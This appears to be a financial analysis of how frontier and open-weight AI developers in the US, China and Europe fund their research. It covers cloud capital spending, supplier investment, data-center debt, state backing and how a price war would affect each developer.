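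In one quarter, Alphabet spent 121 percent of its operating cash flow on capital projects. To cover the gap, it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). But the quarter was unusual because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, apparently mostly for the AI chips it has begun selling to other companies. Without those two items it would have roughly broken even, and over the previous twelve months its operations brought in about $20 billion more than it spent on capital projects.

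Amazon is further from covering its capital spending with the cash its business generates. In the year to September, its operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). It therefore spent about $1.25 on capital projects for each dollar of operating cash flow. Not all of this spending is for AI, since the $220 billion planned for 2026 also covers robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026).

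Microsoft still had cash left over, partly because other companies' delays in delivering computing capacity reduced its spending in the quarter to about $5 billion less than planned.

Capital spending greatly overstates what these companies spend on frontier research. Amazon's goes mostly to its cloud business, AWS, which rents computers to customers, including Anthropic. The parent companies don't publish how much computing power they use to train their own models, so their accounts show that they can afford a frontier research program but not how large theirs is.

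They also depend more on outside investors than they used to. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. S&P Global Ratings, which Yicai cites, expects these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent the day after its results, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent in after-hours trading. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plan.

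A fall in the price of AI models would barely reduce the advertising profits that fund Google's research. Google also has a defensive reason to keep developing AI, because people who ask a chatbot a question may not search Google for the answer and see its ads. Lower profits from selling models would not weaken that reason, and a good open-weight chatbot could strengthen it.

### Meta's reasoning about open models

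Meta released the weights of its Llama models from 2023 onward. In 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta's business didn't rely on selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" as it would for closed developers. Fortune (2025) repeats the statement alongside the usual commercial argument against open release, that competitors can copy and adapt the model.

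Meta depends very little on selling access to its models. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Everything else, including any sales of AI, made up 2.4 percent. If Meta had given all of its models away that quarter, it would have lost at most $1.5 billion in revenue, compared with its capital spending of $34.9 billion.

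But Meta's behavior has changed since 2024. In late 2025, it turned to a closed model, Spark, to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). In August 2026, it began charging for Muse Code, a coding tool, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (Gizchina, *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut*, 2026). Days later, it released a family of small open-weight models and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to win political support and to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of its competitors'.

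When Meta published those weights in October as Muse Spark Open, it already had newer models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is probably a version of Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. The open model came out after Spark 1.3 and a few days after Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, which is closed.

The license also leaves open the possibility of sales, because companies with revenue of more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to use Muse Spark Open in their products. Lambert says other developers of open-weight models use such thresholds to get a share of what hosts earn. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

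So Meta now gives away its second-best models and sells its best, as a company might if it had begun to worry about undercutting itself. Revenue from these sales is still small. Meta told investors that Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as efficient within a year so that it can become profitable once sales are large. Until then, Meta is funding Muse with advertising revenue.

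Meta earns $63 billion a quarter from advertising, so it can easily afford to release models that push down OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Muse Spark Open probably adds only modest pressure for now, since Lambert ranks it behind Kimi K3, which came out three months earlier. But he also finds that customers adopt Western open-weight models far more readily than equally good Chinese ones.

### SpaceX

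SpaceX merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Unusually, it earns money from AI by renting computers to xAI's competitors.

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for Colossus 1, a data center that xAI had used for Grok. SpaceX had trouble linking the data center to its others because of connection delays and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg, cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). In September, SpaceX's finance chief put the company's yearly income from renting out AI capacity at $41.1 billion, after an unnamed customer agreed to pay another $1.11 billion a month, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which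 Parekh attributes to its AI business.

Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, considers whether SpaceX signed these deals to look better before its share sale, because computers were scarce, or because it is unusually good at building data centers. He thinks all three are probably true.

The rent can help pay for xAI's research even if few people buy Grok, but it still depends partly on model sales. Colossus 1 alone accounts for more than a third of the $41.1 billion, and Anthropic pays for it with money from its customers and investors. If a price war left Anthropic unable to pay, xAI would lose funding too, although it would get some computers back.

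### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal that shows how supplier investment works:

1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
3. Microsoft could add that promise to its order book, the total of signed contracts that customers have yet to use and pay for.
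4. Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to provide the capacity. Nvidia records a sale, and Microsoft records capital spending.
5. As Anthropic uses the computers, it pays Microsoft, which records cloud revenue.
6. Nvidia and Microsoft keep their Anthropic shares, which gain or lose value with the company.

Some of the money therefore moves in a circle, from Nvidia to Anthropic to Microsoft and back to Nvidia. But the two investments total at most $15 billion and the computing bill is $30 billion, so Anthropic has to find at least half of the money elsewhere. Parekh reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus put what it owed Microsoft at $31 billion in October 2026, so the contract had not shrunk.

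The investors may gain more from the shares than from the sales. At the $350 billion valuation reported that month, $15 billion would have bought 4.3 percent of Anthropic. If later share sales reduced this to 3.5 percent, the stake would be worth about $52 billion at the November 2026 offering price, more than the whole Azure contract.

Suppliers have provided an even larger share of OpenAI's funding. When OpenAI announced a funding round in February 2026, Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. Together that is about two-thirds of the round's final $122 billion, though much of Amazon's money depended on later conditions. OpenAI in turn agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from AWS over eight years. In Anthropic's November share sale, by contrast, chipmakers and cloud companies provided 22 percent of the money.

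A supplier can also fund an AI developer with its own shares. In October 2025, the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. The right takes effect in stages as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. If the price rises enough, the shares work like a very large discount on the chips, and AMD's other shareholders pay for it.

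Suppliers have reasons to invest that ordinary shareholders lack. Nvidia profits from chip sales whichever developer wins, and cloud companies want customers for their data centers. But Google and Amazon also train models that compete with Anthropic's. According to Parekh, Anthropic told investors that its big cloud partners had offered less capacity than it wanted and increasingly saw it as a competitor. A supplier's support can therefore end for reasons unrelated to a developer's margins.

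### Borrowing to build data centers

Lenders need somebody to pay rent on the building and the machines for long enough to repay the loan, whether or not a developer reaches transformative AI.

Meta, for example, has promised 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of its data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, or about $8 billion. Outside owners and their lenders provide the other $33 billion. Meta will rent the data centers from 2028 in Texas and from 2029 in Louisiana, so it gets computers without paying for most of the construction up front, and the rent appears in its accounts years later. Fitzgerald, who describes the arrangement, isn't sure whether even Meta's 20 percent will be recorded as capital spending.

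The table of capital spending is incomplete because it leaves out debt of this kind. At the end of September, Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion for other obligations and leases that had not yet started. Some of this is for energy and for chips it will resell, but the total is larger than Anthropic's compute commitments.

The safety of such a loan depends on the tenant. Suppose a data center costs 100, with 20 from the owners and 80 from lenders. The tenant pays 12 a year in rent. The lenders get 9 of that and the owners get 3. If the tenant negotiates the rent down by a quarter, the owners get nothing but the lenders still get their 9. If the tenant leaves and a new one pays only 6, the lenders lose a third of what they are owed.

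Lenders who finance a data center for Meta to rent can count on Meta's advertising profits, but if the tenant is OpenAI, they have to count on its investors or on someone else's guarantee. That is why Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's data center in Ohio matters. Such a guarantee makes the loan possible, but Nvidia would probably have to pay at a bad time for its own business, because if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, it would also be buying fewer chips.

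The equipment adds another risk. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so a lender repaid over fifteen years is relying on the current tenant or the next one to pay for at least one new set of machines.

Debt-financed computing capacity also takes longer to build than the announcements suggest. Parekh counts at least 47 large American data center projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. He cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35 percent of planned capacity is credible. Cipher, a former bitcoin miner, agreed to absorb the first $359 million of cost overruns at a Texas site meant for Anthropic. So part of the debt-financed capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 may never be built, even if developers' sales are excellent.

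### Sovereign wealth funds and governments

A sovereign wealth fund invests a country's savings, often from oil or trade surpluses. Such funds have become large investors in frontier developers. GIC, which manages much of Singapore's reserves, jointly led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, was also among the main backers. Anthropic did not disclose how much each contributed. MGX had also helped start Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, in January 2025. President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, but private companies and MGX were to provide the money.

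Gulf states have more to invest than most private funds. In a memo to employees that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more available, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He disliked enriching authoritarian governments but thought the company should accept the money if it didn't give the investors control. Such funding appeals to a developer worried about margins because oil revenue does not fall when competing models such as Kimi get cheaper.

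Still, these funds mostly buy the same shares at the same price as other investors, and they want a return. Their governments may accept a lower return if the investment also brings them AI chips, local data centers or influence in Washington. No published terms show how much lower.

Direct government spending is tiny by comparison. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum is a little over 1 percent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. These contracts are also sales, so a government that switched to an open-weight model would further reduce these companies' revenue.

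Tax rules are probably worth more. A 2025 law lets American companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them. At the federal rate of 21 percent, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers saves $21 billion in tax that year, instead of the $4.2 billion it would save by spreading the deduction evenly over five years. It pays more tax later, so the benefit is much like an interest-free loan. Alphabet and Amazon can use the deduction directly. A company with losses, like OpenAI, has no tax to save, so it benefits only if the companies that rent it servers pass on some of the gain.

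The US government could do much more by guaranteeing loans. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9 to 5 percent, the borrower would save $4 billion a year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" in November 2025. She quickly backed away from it, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the shares of large AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. If the fund paid nothing for its shares, the companies would get no new cash, and existing shareholders' claim on any payoff from transformative AI would halve. Private investors would then have less reason to fund research, so research funding could fall unless the fund made up the difference.

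Dean Ball's end state, in which only governments pay for frontier models, is therefore a long way off in the United States. (Chinese developers can draw on parent companies and state support of their own.)

### How weak model sales could reach these sources

Cloud companies have years of contracted income. AWS's order book stood at $578 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, and Microsoft's at $677 billion. Much of this consists of commitments from two companies that still have to earn or raise the money.

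According to its draft prospectus, Anthropic owed AWS $110 billion. OpenAI had signed contracts with AWS for $38 billion in November 2025 and $100 billion in February 2026. Together these commitments make up as much as 43 percent of AWS's order book, less whatever the two developers have already used. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion order book.

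This dependence is less risky for Amazon than that percentage suggests. If both developers paid a fifth less, AWS would lose about $50 billion over eight to ten years, or $5 billion to $6 billion a year, compared with its annualized revenue of $184 billion. Oracle is much more exposed. Its roughly $300 billion contract with OpenAI would have made up more than half of the $523 billion order book it reported in December 2025. Smaller companies that build data centers for one or two tenants have almost nothing else to rely on.

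Suppliers and lenders may not replace a developer's lost profits, because they expect to be repaid from those profits. The December 4 sell-off was a mild loss of confidence of this kind.

An important limit to this is that cloud companies also earn money when customers choose open-weight models. The earlier customer pays $100 for a closed model through a cloud company, which keeps $20 as its cut. If the developer also rents the $40 of serving compute from the cloud company, the developer has $40 left. If the customer then switches to an open-weight model on the same cloud for $45, and it needs about as much computing power, the cloud company's income falls from $60 to $45 and the developer gets nothing.

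Amazon seems to have planned for competition among similar models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality to coexist within two or three years, and wants customers to use several of them through Amazon. Meta made Muse Spark Open available for download on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds on the day of its release. Cloud companies and chipmakers should therefore worry less about cheap models than about a fall in total AI use. If lower prices lead customers to use much more AI, these suppliers could gain while closed developers lose.

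A cloud company whose customers are happy with open-weight models still has money to invest, but it has less reason to finance Anthropic's next training run. Google and Amazon could still spend the money on their own training runs.

### Ordinary supplier finance or disguised weak demand?

Many industries work this way. Aircraft makers help airlines buy planes, and car makers lend to drivers. A supplier often knows more than a bank about whether the customer is using the equipment well, and it can find another buyer for the equipment if the customer fails. This partly solves the problem Hall and Lerner describe, that outside investors can't judge research. Nvidia and Microsoft can see how heavily Anthropic uses its computers without having to understand its unreleased models.

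There is also good evidence of demand for the computers. Jassy says customers take up AWS's new AI chips almost as fast as it can install them. Anthropic asked for more capacity than its partners would sell, and SpaceX found a tenant for a data center it had struggled to use.

A shortage of computers shows that developers want them, but developers can bid for them with investors' money, so the shortage doesn't show that customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

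The accounting can make this hard to see. Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker 3 to make. The chipmaker reports sales of 10 and a gross profit of 7, and it owns shares that it bought for 10, but no user of AI has paid anything yet. If the developer fails and the shares become worthless, the chipmaker loses 10 on them, for an overall loss of 3, the same as if it had given the chips away. Until then, its accounts show growing sales and a profit.

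Something similar happened to Lucent, an American maker of telephone network equipment. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion of financing to its customers, many of them young companies with little revenue. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of them, Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that, unlike Lucent, it didn't rely on financing its customers to increase sales. Since then it has promised OpenAI $30 billion and guaranteed the Ohio data center, which makes the comparison harder to dismiss.

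Which description fits depends on how much of a developer's computing bill its own customers pay. Anthropic's sales covered its running costs in the first nine months of 2026, including the computers, so its suppliers' investments look like ordinary finance for a fast-growing customer. (Some of those sales are to large technology companies, however. Two customers provided about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year, and Parekh notes that Microsoft and Meta have since cut their spending on Claude.)

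OpenAI fits the worrying description better. Its sales covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter, and suppliers had promised about two-thirds of its largest funding round. OpenAI has many customers, but their payments do not yet cover the computers it has ordered. If open-weight models kept its prices low for several years, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle would have to decide whether to keep financing a customer that couldn't pay them back.

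## How developers of open-weight models pay for their own research

Open-weight developers, which push prices down, also need money for research. In the first half of 2026, two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, each lost more than two dollars for every dollar of sales. Published weights stay available whatever happens to their developer, but a model without a successor falls further behind newer models every month.

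Open-weight models put pressure on closed developers' prices only as long as somebody keeps paying to develop new ones. In the earlier pricing example, with a lag of three months, the closed developer could charge at most 7. If open-weight developers released nothing for a year while closed models kept improving, the lag would grow to 15 months and the limit would rise to 19.

### Alibaba and DeepSeek

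Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, had revenue of 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The average per year is about 30 times Zhipu's annual research spending, although Alibaba will rent many of the computers to cloud customers. Customers who run Qwen on Alibaba's cloud pay Alibaba for the computers, so the company can profit from a model it gives away. It also owns part of Moonshot, a competitor, having paid about $800 million for a stake of roughly 36 percent in 2024.

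DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with mathematical models. The fund paid for DeepSeek's research and computers, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026 and another 105.5 billion in October, roughly $23 billion in all. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself and still holds more than three-quarters of the company.

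Accounts differ on why Liang changed course. Huxiu stresses the loss of researchers. DeepSeek's V4 report lists nearly 300 authors, ten of whom had already left when it came out, and the company's stock options had no market price that employees could weigh against an offer from Tencent or ByteDance. The Information (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising. Both accounts may be true, and neither involves shrinking margins. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek would do anything that makes its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

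DeepSeek's prices are low but still well above what it costs to serve its API customers. In the first seven months of 2026, it had revenue of 475 million yuan (about $71 million) and an overall gross margin of 44.6 percent, but its API margin was 82.9 percent, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek’s first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*. That API margin is about as high as the estimates for Anthropic. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, serving those customers cost about 80 million yuan, and everything else, presumably mostly the free chatbot, cost about 180 million.

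For now, the supply of chips probably limits DeepSeek's research more than money does. Its net loss for the seven months was 715 million yuan. At that rate, the money it raised in 2026 would last more than a century, so it must be planning to spend far more. It wants to build a data center in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei can supply only about 16,000 at first and has raised the price.

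### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have to publish accounts. The table draws on each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), with Zhipu's figures converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| First half of 2026, millions of dollars | Zhipu | MiniMax |
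|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 142 | 117 |
| Growth over a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross profit | 37 | 21 |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 317 | 297 |
| Adjusted net loss | 292 | 293 |
| Cash and investments at the end of June | 594 | 1,323 |
| Bank loans | 331 | 134 |

Zhipu's gross profit would have paid for 12 percent of its research, and MiniMax's for 7 percent. Shareholders and banks paid for the rest. The two research budgets together came to $614 million for half a year, which is small by American standards. OpenAI spent that much on research and development about every twelve days in 2025.

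Both companies report rising margins, but both claims need context. Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. A summary of its prospectus by the GitHub user saranormous gives gross margins of 65 percent in 2023 and 56 percent in 2024. The API business made up 86.5 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, and its margin rose from roughly zero to 24.6 percent in a year. As sales shifted to this lower-margin business, Zhipu's overall margin fell by about half, but the company sold five times as much and earned 2.6 times the gross profit.

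MiniMax's gross margin fell by almost half, from about 34 percent in the second half of 2025 to 17.9 percent in the first half of 2026. Revenue more than doubled between those two half-years, but gross profit rose only from about $16 million to $21 million. The 34 percent comes from subtracting first-half results from the full-year revenue of $79.0 million and gross profit of $20.1 million in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). MiniMax itself compares the 17.9 percent with 12.1 percent a year earlier. One likely reason for the fall since late 2025 is that MiniMax now gets most of its revenue from its API and other business services, where it competes directly with other cheap models, and less from consumer products such as its video generator Hailuo.

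Headline losses can be misleading here, as they are for Anthropic. MiniMax reported a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, mostly because the shares it had promised to early investors rose in value. Excluding such items, it lost $250.9 million, according to the financial data company Quartr.

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, has not published accounts. Its annual recurring revenue, a measure similar to annualized revenue, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). In July it sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion (given in Singapore dollars in the title of ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026)). It then began seeking more at a valuation of $50 billion, as Dina's *Moonshot chases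 $50bn valuation with a double raise* (2026) had reported a week earlier. In September it applied to list in Hong Kong.

At a $35 billion valuation, investors were paying 117 times Moonshot's June revenue figure, compared with about 18 times revenue for Anthropic. This year's margins can't explain a price that high, and a company that gives away its best model has less obvious ways than Anthropic to earn large profits later. The expectations argument therefore seems to fit Moonshot better than it fits the American companies it was meant for.

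### American and European developers

Few Western companies now try to compete at the frontier with open-weight models, and most of those that do have another business. Meta sells advertising, and Amazon, the developer of Ergo, sells cloud computing. Nvidia develops the open-weight Nemotron models and sells chips, which companies need to run them.

The French developer Mistral is the main independent exception. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. It released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, but had kept an earlier model, Medium 3, closed. Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 in a round led by Nvidia. It planned to build open-weight frontier models and sell services to large companies and governments. Each sum is less than one month of Anthropic's computing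 bill at the late-2026 rate.

### Why following costs less

Leading AI developers use much of their research compute to find out what doesn't work. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of the models it sold. A follower that knows an approach has succeeded can skip many of the failures, even if the leader never explains its method.

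Open-weight developers often use methods that other organizations have explained publicly. Zhipu's interim results name several of the methods behind its models, including some that others published. DeepSeek papers introduced manifold-constrained hyperconnection, which keeps very large models stable in training, and GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. Zhipu also built the software that serves its newest cheap model on top of SGLang, a free program that began at American universities. Open-weight developers therefore save each other money, and closed developers can use the same papers.

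Efficient design also keeps costs down. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion of them for any one token, which cuts the computation per token to about one-eighteenth of what using all of them would require. Zhipu also avoided paying for a new base model for the larger GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2. It spent one month on additional training with long practice tasks, and reports that the model finished over 50 percent more of the tasks in Zhipu's own coding test.

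The disputed way to save money is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained text written by other AI models.

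In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. The count measures the exchanges Anthropic detected, but not how much they improved the three companies' models.

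MiniMax would have paid about $390,000 for the 13 million answers if each had 2,000 tokens and Claude cost $15 per million output tokens. The answers save money by replacing more expensive work, such as having experts write examples by hand and running experiments to find out which examples help. But MiniMax still spent $297 million on research in the following half-year, so copied answers evidently don't remove most of the cost.

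American officials have also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that export rules keep out of China. If so, Moonshot made part of its progress with chips it may not be able to get again, and its next model could cost more.

### Earning money from a free model

Most customers don't want to run a model with trillions of parameters on their own machines. They pay someone else to do it, and the developer is an obvious choice, because it has the newest version first and knows how to run it well. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July and published the weights on July 27, which gave it more than a week without competing hosts. (It didn't have enough computers to use the advantage fully.)

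Other hosts keep what they earn unless the license or a contract gives the developer a share. Moonshot has been negotiating such a share with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). In the earlier example, a customer pays a cloud company $45 to use an open-weight model. If the developer received a tenth of that, it would get $4.50, while the developer of the closed model that the open one replaced had $40 left. Almost all of the $4.50 would be profit, since the cloud company pays for the computers, but the developer would need about nine such customers to earn as much as the closed model's developer did from one.

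Zhipu considers wide distribution of its weights necessary for getting feedback from real work, which it can use in training. Free weights also serve as advertising. The accounts don't show how much these indirect benefits are worth, although Zhipu cut its marketing costs by 15 percent while its revenue grew fivefold.

#### Higher prices and closed releases

Zhipu's average API price doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, and it raised its subscription prices too. DeepSeek also raised prices in late summer. Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's annualized revenue rose from $500 million in August to $1 billion in September.

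Zhipu could double its prices, even though anyone can download its models, because other hosts need chips, which were scarce, and because Zhipu had moved to better models for which customers would pay more. Not all prices rose. Zhipu sells GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, and Mo and Baptista report in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices.

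Zhipu also reports that its serving cost per token has fallen by 80 percent since the start of the year. These numbers are hard to reconcile with its margin of 24.6 percent. In 2025 the API business spent about 81 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. If the price doubled and the cost fell by 80 percent, it would spend about 8 cents and have a margin of 92 percent. Much of the improvement probably came after June or applied only to some models. If it was real and general, Zhipu's results for the second half of 2026 should look much more like DeepSeek's.

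Some developers now keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Meta did with Muse Wonder a year later. Companies like these, with rich parent companies or large businesses, could most easily afford to give their models away. Yet Moonshot, which needs the money more, published its strongest model. A newcomer may need the attention that open weights bring if it doesn't already have millions of customers to sell to directly.

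### Chinese state support

According to Yang's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), state investors supplied only about 2 percent of DeepSeek's first funding round but 27 percent of its second. Their share of the second round was about 28 billion yuan, or $4.3 billion. The state investors include the insurer China Life and two telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, whose participation Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) confirms from company registration records. China Mobile has also invested in Moonshot. In 2025, investors backed by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan into Zhipu.

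Some of this funding is ordinary investment rather than aid. China Mobile may simply want a stake in a fast-growing company whose models it can offer to its customers. Private investors led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL provided most of DeepSeek's money, and there's no sign that state investors paid more for their shares than private investors did.

Zhipu and MiniMax reported little income that could have come from cash grants. Zhipu's entire "other income" in the first half of 2026, which includes interest on its bank deposits, was 41 million yuan, less than 2 percent of its research spending. MiniMax's was 2.7 percent. However, a company can also record a grant as a reduction in its costs, and discounted computing or electricity does not appear as income. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments, including Inner Mongolia's, were cutting power bills by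 up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips.

Zhipu's bank loans are a stronger hint of state support. They more than tripled in six months, to 2.2 billion yuan, without collateral. Lenders usually avoid research companies whose losses, like Zhipu's, are twice their revenue. The state owns most large Chinese banks and may have encouraged them to lend, but Zhipu also had 4 billion yuan in cash and a very high share price, so a bank might have lent to it for purely commercial reasons.

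State involvement can make it harder for developers to raise money. Moonshot had to dismantle its overseas holding company after Chinese regulators changed the rules, which made a share sale more difficult, according to Osawa in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

On this evidence, the Chinese state is investing more in open-weight developers and may be an important source of cheap credit and electricity, but it does not yet pay for most of their research. It could pay for much more, because the combined research budgets of Zhipu and MiniMax are about $1.2 billion a year, a small sum for a government that considers the technology strategic.

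### Whom low prices hurt most

If a price cut leaves sales volume and costs unchanged, the percentage fall in gross profit equals the percentage price cut divided by the gross margin. A company with a 20 percent margin therefore loses all its gross profit when prices fall by 20 percent. The table shows the effect of a 20 percent cut on five developers, and its last column compares the lost revenue with each company's research spending in the same period.

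| | Gross margin | Fall in gross profit | Lost revenue as a share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | 18% | 112% | 8% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 26% | 76% | 9% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 43% | 47% | 14% |
| DeepSeek, January to July 2026 | 45% | 45% | not published |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about 80% | 25% | up to 55% |

Anthropic's last figure counts only research compute, so its share of all research spending would be lower. Its margin may also be lower, since The Standard cites a company forecast of 63 percent for the full year, which would reduce gross profit by 32 percent.

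A price war would wipe out MiniMax's gross profit and take a much smaller share of Anthropic's. But MiniMax pays for little of its research from sales, so the loss would equal only 8 percent of its research budget. Anthropic would lose a much larger share of its research budget because its customers pay for its research.

Independent open-weight developers depend on investors, which makes them surprisingly hard to drive out of business through low prices alone. They could fail if investors decided that the sales would never come. A long price war could persuade investors of this, especially if each year's results again showed fast growth and almost no gross profit.

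Second-tier closed developers are in a worse position than either the leading closed developers or the developers of open models. They have little or no lead over open models to charge for, and they don't get the publicity of a free release. Several companies have already abandoned this approach. The German developer Aleph Alpha shifted away from building large general models in 2024. The Chinese startup 01.AI stopped training its largest models in early 2025 and began selling business tools built on DeepSeek's models. Baidu, which has income from its search engine, had long argued for closed models, but in 2025 it made its chatbot free and released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

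### Which companies a squeeze would remove

How long a company can keep losing money depends on its cash, its losses and its share price. At the end of June, Zhipu had enough cash for about a year at its recent rate of loss. In early September the stock market valued the company at $66 billion, so selling 1 percent of its shares at that price would pay for a year of research. If the shares lost 90 percent of their value, it would have to sell 10 percent every year to fund the same research.

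A falling share price has already made it more expensive for MiniMax to raise money. In mid-June its market value was $17.7 billion, or about HK$440 a share. A month later it sold new shares at HK$268, giving up 10 percent of the enlarged company to raise about $1.2 billion. It also borrowed about $830 million through bonds that the lenders can exchange for shares at HK$335. If the share price stays below that until the bonds fall due in 2027, MiniMax will have to repay them in cash.

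With both sums, MiniMax had about $3.3 billion. That would last more than five years at the first-half rate, but its adjusted loss had doubled in a year. If the loss kept doubling every year, the money would run out in a little over two years, and sooner if MiniMax had to repay the bonds.

DeepSeek is much safer from investors taking their money back, because most of its outside investors agreed to keep their stakes for five years. Huxiu expects that those from the first round won't be able to sell before 2031, even if the company goes public soon. Alibaba, Meta and Amazon don't need AI investors.

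A squeeze would probably remove second-tier closed developers first, then independents such as MiniMax, Zhipu and Mistral if investors lost patience. The best researchers would stay in the field, since Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi were hiring them from DeepSeek even in good times and would have less competition for the rest. The race would continue among companies with advertising, shopping or cloud profits, a few developers that had raised enough money in time, and perhaps some that a government had decided to rescue.

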